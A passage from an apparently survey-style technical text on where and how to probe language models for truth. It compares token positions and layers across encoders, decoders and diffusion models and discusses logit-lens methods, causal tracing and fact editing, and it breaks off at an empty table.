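In Llama and Gemma, blocking attention lowered accuracy about as much as putting the passage last, as expected if the explanation is correct. In Qwen it lowered accuracy far more. With attention blocked, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on science questions fell from 97.8% to 24.5%, compared with 93% when the passage came last, so the block must have damaged something besides access to the passage. Patching helped Qwen and Gemma but not Llama. Repeating the options was the only change that helped all 21 models, and it recovered a little over half of the loss.

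The gap was widest when the correct answer was option A (22.4 points) and narrowest when it was D (9.9). Ok and Lee attribute this to D being nearest the passage, but a model that tends to pick D when unsure would produce the same pattern. The problem also occurs outside multiple choice. When ten decoders wrote free answers to questions about a passage, putting the question first lowered their F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 11.7 points.

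### Does bidirectional attention remove the gap?

Ok and Lee report a gap of only 0.02 points for six encoders from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. But these encoders could not do the task. Their average scores were between 21% and 24%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that ignores the passage in both orders will show no gap, so this result is not evidence about attention.

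The FLAN-T5 result is more informative. Its four sizes averaged between 49% and 77%, and the mean gap was 2.30 points across them and 1.39 in the largest. Ok and Lee gave the whole prompt to the encoder, where the options can attend to a passage that follows them.

The best control is Dream, a masked diffusion language model with seven billion parameters. Its base version scored 77.56% with the passage first and 77.99% with it last, and its instruction-tuned version scored 79.60% and 78.10%. Without the passage, both scored about 61.5%, so Dream used the passage in both orders.

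FalconMamba-7B, a recurrent model, had a gap of about 18 points. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that combines standard attention with a recurrent-style form, had a gap of 20 points in the only test it was used in. Smaller Mamba models scored at chance, so they are as uninformative as the encoders. Reading strictly from left to right therefore seems to cause the gap, whether or not the model uses standard attention.

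Larger models also show the gap, but step-by-step reasoning nearly removes it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.35% with the passage first and 75.50% with it last. With step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 92.90% and 90.93%. The reasoning tokens come after both the options and the passage, so their states can combine information from both.

These tests all examine the models' answers rather than using truth probes. For a decoder, though, the equation above implies that when the evidence comes after the claim, no probe can find its effect in the states over the claim. For FLAN-T5 and Dream, the results show only that the information reaches the output, and a probe would still be needed to find where it is stored.

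### Reading one vector from an encoder

Most probes take one vector per text, so a researcher has to pick one token's vector or combine several. A common choice in an encoder is the special first token, which can attend to the whole text but may not attend to it evenly. *LMK > CLS* (2026) examined an encoder fine-tuned to summarise documents in that token's vector. On documents of more than 8,192 tokens, the token's final-layer attention fell mostly on the opening, and training on short texts made this worse. The first token is a poor choice for a claim near the end of a long document, though it is reasonable for a one-sentence statement.

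Another option is to add a masked word, as in "the answer is [MASK]", and read the hidden state at the mask. The model has to predict the missing word from that state, so this position is the closest equivalent to a decoder's last token. Ok and Lee's encoders did no better than guessing when they answered at such a position, but a trained probe might still find information there that the word predictions don't reveal.

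Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose among them, but it dilutes local information. If one state in twenty holds information about whether the statement is true, averaging reduces it to a twentieth of its strength. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes attention pooling, which instead learns how much weight to give each token. This could find the relevant tokens automatically, but it makes the probe more complex, so its success is harder to interpret.

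### Reading one vector from a decoder

In a decoder, the first token holds no information about the text that follows, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) placed a trainable summary token in front of the input to Llama-3.2-3B and used it for classification. The F1 score was 0.301 on one dataset and zero on the other, while the last token worked well on both. The paper attributes the low scores to its limited training budget, but longer training would not let the token attend to the input.

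Averaging is possible in a decoder, but it mixes the last state with many that have seen only part of the text. For contrast pairs it adds nothing at all, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out. Suppose two texts of $L$ tokens differ only in ending with "Yes" or "No". Their earlier states $h_i$ are identical and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

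$$\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i<L}h_i+h_{\text{Yes}}\Big)-\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_{i<L}h_i+h_{\text{No}}\Big)=\frac{h_{\text{Yes}}-h_{\text{No}}}{L}$$

The result is the difference between the last tokens, divided by the length of the text. Gorbett and colleagues checked this on 5,030 true and false statements, and the two differences always pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

Dividing by the number of tokens does harm when lengths vary. The short factual statements had a median of 17 to 20 tokens and the film reviews about 195, so a probe trained on the statements and applied to the reviews would receive inputs about a tenth of the usual size. Switching to the last token raised the AUROC of difference-in-means probes by 0.022 on average, with no gain on the short statements, and made no difference to logistic regression. In an encoder, the states of earlier tokens don't cancel, because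 changing the last word can change all of them.

The last token also has a drawback, because it retains a trace of the answer word that mean normalisation is meant to remove. Gorbett and colleagues found that the constant difference this trace creates was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between statements. A CCS probe that detects only the answer word can reach a loss of about 0.0001, while probes that track truth stay near 0.01. Gorbett and colleagues therefore advise rejecting any run whose output barely varies between statements, rather than choosing a run by loss alone.

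A direction found at the last token may not work at other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* applied such a direction to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than reading the last token alone. Directions fitted on all tokens might do better, but the paper did not test them.

### Bidirectional and causal scorers

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of attention within one model. They trained small add-ons to Dream that judged whether its solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. One version kept Dream's bidirectional attention and the other used a causal mask.

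On finished solutions, the causal scorer had an AUROC of 0.61 when it averaged over tokens and 0.73 when it read the last token. The bidirectional scorer had an AUROC of 0.78, so reading the last token closed about 70% of the gap between the two scorers when the causal one averaged. In a related test, a bidirectional scorer was about equally accurate with the last token (91.83%) and the average (91.78%).

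This suggests that much of an apparent difference between designs can come from reading a decoder in a way that suits an encoder. The reading method doesn't explain the remaining gap of 0.05. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the bidirectional scorer does better simply because it has access to text to the right, but blanking the right half of each solution changed its AUROC by only about 0.001.

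Part of the reason is probably that Dream learned to use bidirectional attention in pretraining, so the causal scorer had to adapt to a mask the model wasn't built for. Rastogi and Saravia (2026) ran nearly the reverse experiment in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a decoder, to choose between labelled options with and without its causal mask. They read the question and the options either at their last tokens or by averaging over their tokens.

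| Question / options | With the mask, new datasets (%) | Without the mask, new datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token / last token | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| Average / last token | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Average / average | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Last token / average | 76.2 | 64.4 |

Removing the mask lowered accuracy in every row. The last token was best with the mask, and averaging over the question was clearly better without it. Both studies show that the best place to read depends on the attention pattern, even when the model is the same. In both, the model did better with the kind of attention it had in pretraining, but neither study shows that one kind is better for judging truth. Both also trained the model itself, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged.

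### Repeating the input

If a text appears twice in a decoder's input, even the early tokens of the second copy can attend to the whole text. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, used this to get better embeddings, which are vectors that should be close together for texts with similar meanings. They gave Mistral-7B a sentence, asked it to rewrite the sentence, supplied the same sentence again, and averaged the states over the second copy.

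One experiment tested whether repeating a sentence lets the states over its earlier words hold information about its later words. It used sentences with the same beginning, such as "She loves summer", and different endings. When each sentence is given only once, the states over the shared beginning are identical. With repetition, the states over that beginning in the second copy were usually enough on their own to show which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third.

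The repetition method raised Mistral-7B's average score on a set of embedding tests from 45.9 to 55.1. Reading only the last token of a single copy scored 32.5, although that token can attend to the whole text. Adding one random token to the end of each sentence also badly damaged last-token embeddings. But asking the model for a one-word summary and reading the last token scored 55.0, so a suitable prompt can get the model to gather the information there. After fine-tuning, repetition added only 0.7 points.

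These scores compare raw vectors. A trained probe can pick out one weak direction and ignore the rest, so it may still read truth well from a state that makes a bad embedding.

Later work found that repetition also improves answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models with the whole prompt repeated. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and made none significantly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97% at finding the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition improved only five of 28 results and made one worse.

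Repeating the whole prompt does not improve every score. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5% but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. It also roughly quadruples the computation for attention when the model reads the prompt. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict gave an average of 68.3%. The paper notes that the final token is the least useful to repeat, since it already attends to the rest of the prompt.

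None of these studies trained a truth probe on the second copy. The experiment would be easy, and the first copy would serve as a control. If the Chicago sentence appeared twice, anything extra that a probe found at the second "Chicago" must have come from the words after the first "Chicago". The experiment could fail if the model mostly copies the first sentence while processing the second, rather than evaluating the claim again.

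### Where to probe in each design

In an encoder, no position is guaranteed to hold information about whether a statement is true, so it makes sense to try the first token, the average over all tokens, and the words that name what the statement is about. The same applies to the encoder half of an encoder-decoder when the statement is in its input. If the decoder half generates the statement instead, the probe should use a token at or after the end of the statement, as in a decoder-only model.

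In a decoder, the evidence should come before the claim, and every claim should end with the same token, such as the full stop that worked in Llama-2. That token and the few after it are the places to start probing. If the evidence has to come after the claim, the researcher can repeat the claim at the end and probe the second copy.

A comparison between model designs should read each model at its own best token position. Reading both an encoder and a decoder at the first token would miss what the decoder represents about the statement, and averaging over all tokens would also put the decoder at a disadvantage, though less obviously. The best position should be chosen on separate validation data. An encoder has more plausible positions than a decoder, so choosing on the test set would give it more chances to score well by luck.

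## Which layers hold the information

After choosing a token, a researcher has to choose a layer. The training loss is computed only from the last layer's output, so that layer's states have to suit the prediction task. The states in earlier layers only have to supply what later layers use. The information that remains in the last layer should therefore depend on what the model learned to predict, which differs between encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models.

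### One network, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers separately to predict the next word, restore masked words, and translate. For translation, they studied only the encoder. The models had the same architecture, training text and initial weights. The results held across two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different random initializations.

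They wanted to know how much a token's hidden state still reveals about the word it started from. Mutual information measures this as the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers, so they simplified the vectors first. They collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster $c$ in place of the vector. With $w$ as the word, the mutual information is

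$$I(C;W)=\sum_{c,w}p(c,w)\log_2\frac{p(c,w)}{p(c)\,p(w)}$$

Suppose the text contained only "is", "are", "was" and "were", equally often. If every cluster holds the states of just one word, the cluster identifies the word, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the clusters separate present from past tense but mix singular with plural, it is 1 bit. If every cluster contains all four words in equal shares, it is zero.

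Each training objective produced its own pattern. In the left-to-right model, information about the token's own word fell from layer to layer. A second method, which checked what neighbouring states had in common, showed that as the model formed its prediction, information about the previous word also faded while information about the next word grew.

In the masked model, the hidden state at each position at first lost information about the word there and gained information about the surrounding words. The lost information then recovered in the top two layers, where the model reconstructs the word. The translation encoder lost much less information about the word.

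The translation result supports the earlier argument that the final layer of an encoder-decoder's encoder should represent the input well. It also distinguishes this encoder from an encoder-only model such as BERT, whose top layers go back to representing individual words. In BERT, a probe for a property of the whole statement may therefore work better on a layer somewhat below the top.

The left-to-right model also had a causal mask, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of the objective. Voita and colleagues suggest that the missing right-hand context may be one reason its states differed most from those of the other two models. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the measurements concern words, positions and grammar rather than truth. A decoder's states could lose the information that the current word is "Canada" but still encode whether the claim is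 true, if that helps predict what comes next.

### The suffix test

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran a test that bears more directly on truth. The texts in a contrast pair normally end with the proposed answer, so CCS reads the state at "Yes" or "No". Roger added a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgment ("Mark for this question:") after the answer. A probe that reads the model's judgment of the answer should still work with these additions.

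The test used UnifiedQA's encoder half and GPT-J, each at its last layer and eight layers earlier, on the same datasets as Roger's random probes. On UnifiedQA, the suffixes didn't hurt CCS at either layer, and CCS did best at the last layer. On GPT-J, the full stop didn't hurt CCS either, but the longer suffixes made it much worse at the last layer. Reading eight layers earlier, at layer 20 of 28, helped when there was a distracting suffix and made little difference otherwise.

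This result led Roger to speculate that GPT-J uses up its abstractions to predict the next token, while UnifiedQA's encoder passes them to the decoder. In its last layers, GPT-J may remove whatever doesn't help with that prediction. Whether "Yes" was the right answer may affect the word directly after it, but it probably has much less effect on the word after "That's right!".

The hypothesis fits the pattern in Voita and colleagues' left-to-right model and the damage that a misleading prefix did to UnifiedQA's decoder half. But it fits badly with Roger's own finding that logistic regression with labels still worked at GPT-J's last layer when the text ended with a distracting suffix, which Roger could not explain. If the model had removed the information, no probe could have recovered it. Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuned decoders also kept the correct answer readable in their last layer.

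A better guess is that the last layer still encodes truth but less prominently, which would hurt CCS far more than a probe trained with labels. Results from newer decoders are compatible with this. *DePass* (2025) trained supervised truth probes at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models, and the probes' accuracy rose with depth, often passing 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

Training seems to widen the gap between the best layer and the last. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a decoder, for information given in its prompt. Across seven checkpoints, the best layer's advantage over the last grew steadily to 0.317. The last-layer probe still scored 2.3 times chance, and the paper states that the gap is not evidence that information disappears.

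### Encoders and decoders compared layer by layer

The last layer is usually a poor choice in encoders as well as decoders, which suggests that decoders are not the only models that use up abstractions. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT and the recurrent model Mamba on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

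The designs did differ in how their states changed with depth. Skean and colleagues measured how varied the states of the tokens in one prompt are. If $p_i$ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th of their main directions, the prompt entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy $S$ is zero when all tokens have the same state, and $\log 4$ when four tokens have equally long states at right angles to each other. In Pythia the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was deeper in larger models. In BERT it stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

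Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to left-to-right training, and they have some evidence from image models. AIM, which predicts the pieces of an image in order, showed the same drop and did best at its middle layers. Four other image models, two of which learned to restore masked pieces, kept improving up to the last layer. BERT has no such drop, yet its last layer was not its best either, so compression in the middle of the network can't be the whole reason that middle layers do well.

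Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared five encoders with five decoders. They trained linear probes on each layer to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. To correct for chance, they subtracted the score of the same probe on shuffled ratings. Only 0.86% of the best layers in decoders and 7.41% in encoders were in the last fifth of the network, compared with the 20% expected if the best layers were spread evenly. The last layer was never the best in any model.

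Without the correction for chance, the figures were 0.52% and 29.66%, so the size of the difference depends heavily on how the probes are scored. Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that individual models differed more than the two designs did. RoBERTa spread the information widely over its layers, while Qwen3-32B concentrated it in the middle. Their encoders had at most 570 million parameters and their decoders at least 14 billion, so even the remaining difference is hard to attribute to design. The probes also read the state at the word itself, where a decoder has not yet processed the rest of the sentence.

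The best layer also depends on which tokens the probe reads. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) tested 25 models of up to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs that averaged over tokens, but late in the network in 66.8% of runs that read the special first token. Attention takes several layers to gather the relevant information into one token, whereas an average can pick up evidence from individual words in the early layers. Comparing token choices at a single layer, or layers with a single token choice, could therefore miss the best combination.

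In the study's encoders, the last layer was best in only 23.5% of evaluations, and choosing the best layer each time would have gained three percentage points on average. Masked encoders peaked in the late-middle layers. T5 and similar models peaked early for classification and later for multiple-choice questions. The study provides little evidence about decoders, because it included only four small ones and tested them only on multiple-choice questions.

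The last layer can be the right one to read if training puts the information there. In encoders fine-tuned to represent a sentence as one vector, *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found that layer 12, the last, was far better than layers 5 to 7 at matching equivalent concepts. Further fine-tuning made the middle layers worse. Voita and colleagues found the same dependence on the training objective, but here it appears within a single design.

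For models that read from left to right, the middle layers are a fairly safe place to start probing. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) probed the last token of the prompt in 42 combinations of model and task. Accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42, and between one-third and two-thirds of the way up in 35 of them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested a fixed rule for language models of reading the second normalisation step inside the layer at 60% depth. On average, the rule captured 86% of the gain from searching for the best layer and the best component within it.

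It is harder to predict which layers hold the information in masked diffusion language models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden states. LLaDA, trained from scratch as a diffusion model, barely changes it in the first 13 layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 from one layer to the next. The decoder Qwen2.5 has no such run of layers, and neither does Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and still follows its pattern closely after diffusion training. Adding bidirectional attention late in training evidently doesn't make a model's layers behave like those of a model that had it from the start.

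Skipping layers confirmed the difference. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% with four skipped. These tests show which layers the models can do without, but a layer that changes the state only slightly could still make truth easier to read.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) probed six diffusion models for whether the code each model had written would pass its tests. It compared attempts at the same problem, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising hard problems. Peak AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82, and the depth of the peak varied between models. The signal weakened at the last layer in LLaDA-flash and Stable-DiffCoder but stayed strong in DiffuCoder, so bidirectional attention doesn't guarantee a strong signal at the last layer.

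### How a truth direction changes with depth

Most of these comparisons concern general usefulness or word meaning. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead probed for truth at every layer of four Llama and Gemma decoders, always at the final full stop. Their results show that a probe can also be applied at too early a layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on city statements was almost perfect on other city statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to zero from layer 4 to layer 10, the same reversal that Vicidomini found in a smaller decoder. In the middle layers, the probe did well on both kinds of statement.

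Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones but reverses when a statement contains "not". The other, a general direction, works with or without negation. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Directions from late layers were also much more alike than those from early layers, so these results don't suggest that the truth direction breaks up near the output.

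This is a problem for a common way of choosing the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) picks the layer where the variation between true and false statements is largest relative to the variation within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues report that the two directions are still mixed. They also found that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. A layer that separates the training statements well can still be a bad place to look for a general truth direction, and testing on negated statements is an easy way to check.

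The best depth also depends on what the model must do to check a claim. Truth became readable in much later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" than for city locations. It also became readable only in late layers for claims about how many of five or six listed cities are in a given country. If a decoder and an encoder peak at different depths on different material, the material may explain the difference.

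### Reading intermediate layers as words

A probe needs labels or contrast pairs. Another approach needs neither, and converts an intermediate state into words with the model's own output matrix $E$. In a decoder this is the logit lens:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(E^\top h_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction, except that many models first apply a normalisation step. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if it had to produce its output at that layer. In GPT-2, these early predictions gradually approach the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method extracts little from GPT-Neo and works poorly on BLOOM and one of the OPT models, all decoders. The tuned lens corrects for this, and Paulo and colleagues have trained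 it on recurrent models.

Encoders need such a correction even more than decoders do. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi et al., 2023) compared direct reading with a linear map from each layer to the last, fitted on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. It tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, reading BERT's state at a masked word. In BERT's first ten layers, direct reading almost never matched the final prediction. With the map, more than a quarter of the final predictions could already be read from layer 3.

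In one example sentence, someone had shoulder surgery in a certain month or year, and the date is masked. At layer 12, direct reading gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors" as the likeliest words, while the map gave "2009", "2008" and "2010". BERT's final predictions were months. So BERT already represented halfway up that a date belonged there, but in a form that its output matrix could not decode. Direct reading alone would suggest that the middle of an encoder contains far less information than the middle of a decoder.

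The top words a lens shows are guesses at the next word in a decoder and at the missing word in BERT. They don't give a verdict on a statement unless the prompt makes the verdict the word to be predicted, as "This statement is:" does. *PatchLens* adds that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top words. A failed probe is therefore stronger evidence that a layer lacks information about truth than a lens that shows none.

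The encoder half of an encoder-decoder has no output matrix of its own, because its states go to the decoder half. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore used the whole decoder half as the lens. They stop the encoder half at layer $i$, apply its usual final normalisation $f$, and let the decoder half write an answer from the result:

$$\text{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

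When $i$ is the last layer, this is the ordinary model. The method needs no training and produces whole sentences rather than single words.

Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of FLAN-T5 for the capitals of all 193 members of the United Nations. With normal capitalisation, every model gave more correct answers from an intermediate encoder layer than from the top one. When they asked the middle-sized model about Colombia, layer 12 produced a correct sentence naming Bogotá. Layer 16 produced "Colombians are a very friendly people", layer 19 produced "Buenos Aires", and only layer 24, the top layer, named Bogotá again.

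When Langedijk and colleagues wrote the prompts in lower case, the top layer was always best. They suspect tokenisation is responsible. In lower case, 188 of the country names are split into several tokens, compared with 87 in normal spelling, and the model may need more layers to combine the tokens before it can find the capital.

The capitalised result is surprising because the decoder half was trained to read only the top layer. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an encoder half accumulates information up to its last layer, as UnifiedQA's seemed to in Roger's test. But CCS tests whether right and wrong answers can be separated, while DecoderLens tests whether the decoder half can produce the right one.

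The decoder half also contributes its own knowledge, so the output of early layers is easy to overrate. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small model to find values that make a logical formula true. Its third encoder layer was enough to solve formulas that only join simple conditions with "and", but not those in which one variable's value depends on another's. Answers from the first two layers were in the correct format but were right no more often than chance, about 29%. The decoder produced correctly formatted answers even when its input was random noise.

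## How each design looks up a fact

Completing "The Space Needle is located in the city of" is a different task from judging whether "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is true. To complete the sentence, a model has to use the subject (the Space Needle) and the relation (being located in a city) to find the object (Seattle). Decoders, encoders and masked diffusion language models can all do this, but they seem to combine the subject and the relation at different points. This matters for probing because a probe can read a fact only where the model has retrieved it.

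### Causal tracing in decoders

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter for recalling a fact. It is a form of patching, like Marks and Tegmark's test on the Chicago sentence, and runs the model three times:

- The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves every hidden state.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
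- The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

If $P(o)$ is the probability of the right object, the effect of the restored state is

$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the corrupted run with one state restored. The noise lowers the probability by 0.55. Restoring that state raises it by 0.33, which is the indirect effect, and recovers 60% of the loss.

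In GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points, even though that token can be several words before the prediction. States just before the prediction also had a large effect, as expected. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward layers had an effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

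To test this, they tried to change a fact by editing one feed-forward layer, a method they called ROME. It treats the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$, which stands for the subject, into a value $v$, which stands for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key $k_*$ at the subject's last token, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

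$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, limits how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. On one test, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of edits, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so for 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

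Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same location in two newer decoders, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues that the place where tracing finds a fact may not be the best place to edit it.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves through two decoders, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens at a few neighbouring layers at a time.

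Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the flow from the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first, and then the matching information from the subject.

Before that happens, the subject's last token accumulates varied information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted its state into words, as the logit lens does, and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, far higher than at other positions. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL" and "quarterback".

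However, this count measures association rather than truth. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" along with "Indonesia". A probe at the subject might therefore find a word that the model associates with the subject but does not encode as a fact about it.

In the last step, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer, which Geva and colleagues observed in about 70% of predictions. The attention weights themselves often linked subjects to their attributes. This qualifies Meng and colleagues' account, in which the middle feed-forward layers hold the facts and attention only copies them.

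### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in single neurons of BERT, an encoder. A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward layer. They gave BERT a factual sentence with the object masked. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how much each step raised the probability of the right word. They called a fact's high-scoring neurons its knowledge neurons.

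These neurons tended to be more active when BERT expressed the fact. In case studies, Dai and colleagues used them to update or erase facts without fine-tuning. Their method finds neurons that raise the probability of a word, while causal tracing finds the tokens whose states restore it, so the results don't show whether BERT and GPT-2 store a fact at the same position.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that these neurons reflect word patterns more than knowledge. It criticises both Dai and colleagues' work on encoders and ROME's on decoders. The same editing methods can change how a model handles grammar, which is not knowledge of a fact. A neuron that makes "Seattle" more likely after certain words need not represent that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The sceptics object to truth probes on similar grounds.

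### Masked diffusion models

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) provides much more detailed evidence on bidirectional attention. The researchers adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B by masking the subject instead of adding noise to it. The clean input hides only the object, and the corrupted input hides both subject and object. They restored clean states at the subject's tokens and measured the share of the lost probability that came back, where 1 is a full recovery. The table shows the results for LLaDA, with layers numbered from 0.

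| What they restored | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward part of layer 0 | −0.015 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and feed-forward parts of layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

The early layers thus recover about 94% of the effect. To find out what attention in layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one kind of token at a time. Attending to the words of the relation kept 84% of the effect of that layer's attention, attending to other parts of the subject kept 21%, and attending to the masked answer kept none.

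In LLaDA, the state at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" can include information from "is owned by" after the first layer, and the early feed-forward layers then use the subject and relation together to look up the fact. A decoder's causal mask prevents this in the usual word order, because the subject tokens can't attend to the relation that follows them. They can if the prompt puts the relation first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", so the contrast depends on word order as well as design.

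The 84% is a share of 0.238, not of the whole lookup, and its standard error is about a fifth of the estimate. The high score for layers 1–8 alone doesn't show that the relation is unimportant, because Guo and colleagues restored those layers' outputs from the clean run, where the subject had already attended to the relation.

The answer reaches the masked position late. When Guo and colleagues hid the object in LLaDA, the subject's states kept most of their effect until about layer 24, and the masked position took over in the last few layers. Dream showed a similar sequence. When they hid the subject in LLaDA and showed the object instead, the object's states played the role that the subject's states had played.

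Park and Jo compared the designs more directly, pairing Llama-3-8B with LLaDA-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B. All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, mostly in the feed-forward layers, but it was weaker in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Among facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18 to 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Guo and colleagues' 0.94 is consistent with this because it comes from restoring nine layers at all the subject's tokens.

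Dream's early attention may partly serve a function inherited from Qwen, the decoder whose weights Dream started from. Both models showed some extra effect from early attention in this comparison, and Qwen's early attention at the subject can't bring in words that come later. The test that separated attention to the relation from other attention used LLaDA, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for Dream.

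Diffusion models fill in their masks over a series of steps, and the state at "Music" can change from one step to the next as new words appear. A probe's result may therefore depend on which step is read, as well as on the token and layer. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) traces facts across these steps rather than across token positions.

### Editing a fact from both sides

If the model looks up a fact partly by the wording of the relation, an edit fitted to one sentence should work poorly for other wordings. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted each edit to many versions of the same sentence. Some versions hid part of the relation, some added text before or after the sentence, and some hid the subject and showed the new object. The team installed one new value for questions that start from the subject and another for questions that start from the object.

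The BAKE benchmark tests models on reverse questions and counts an answer as correct if the model gives the edited subject a higher probability than the original one.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B, reverse questions (%) | Dream-7B, reverse questions (%) |
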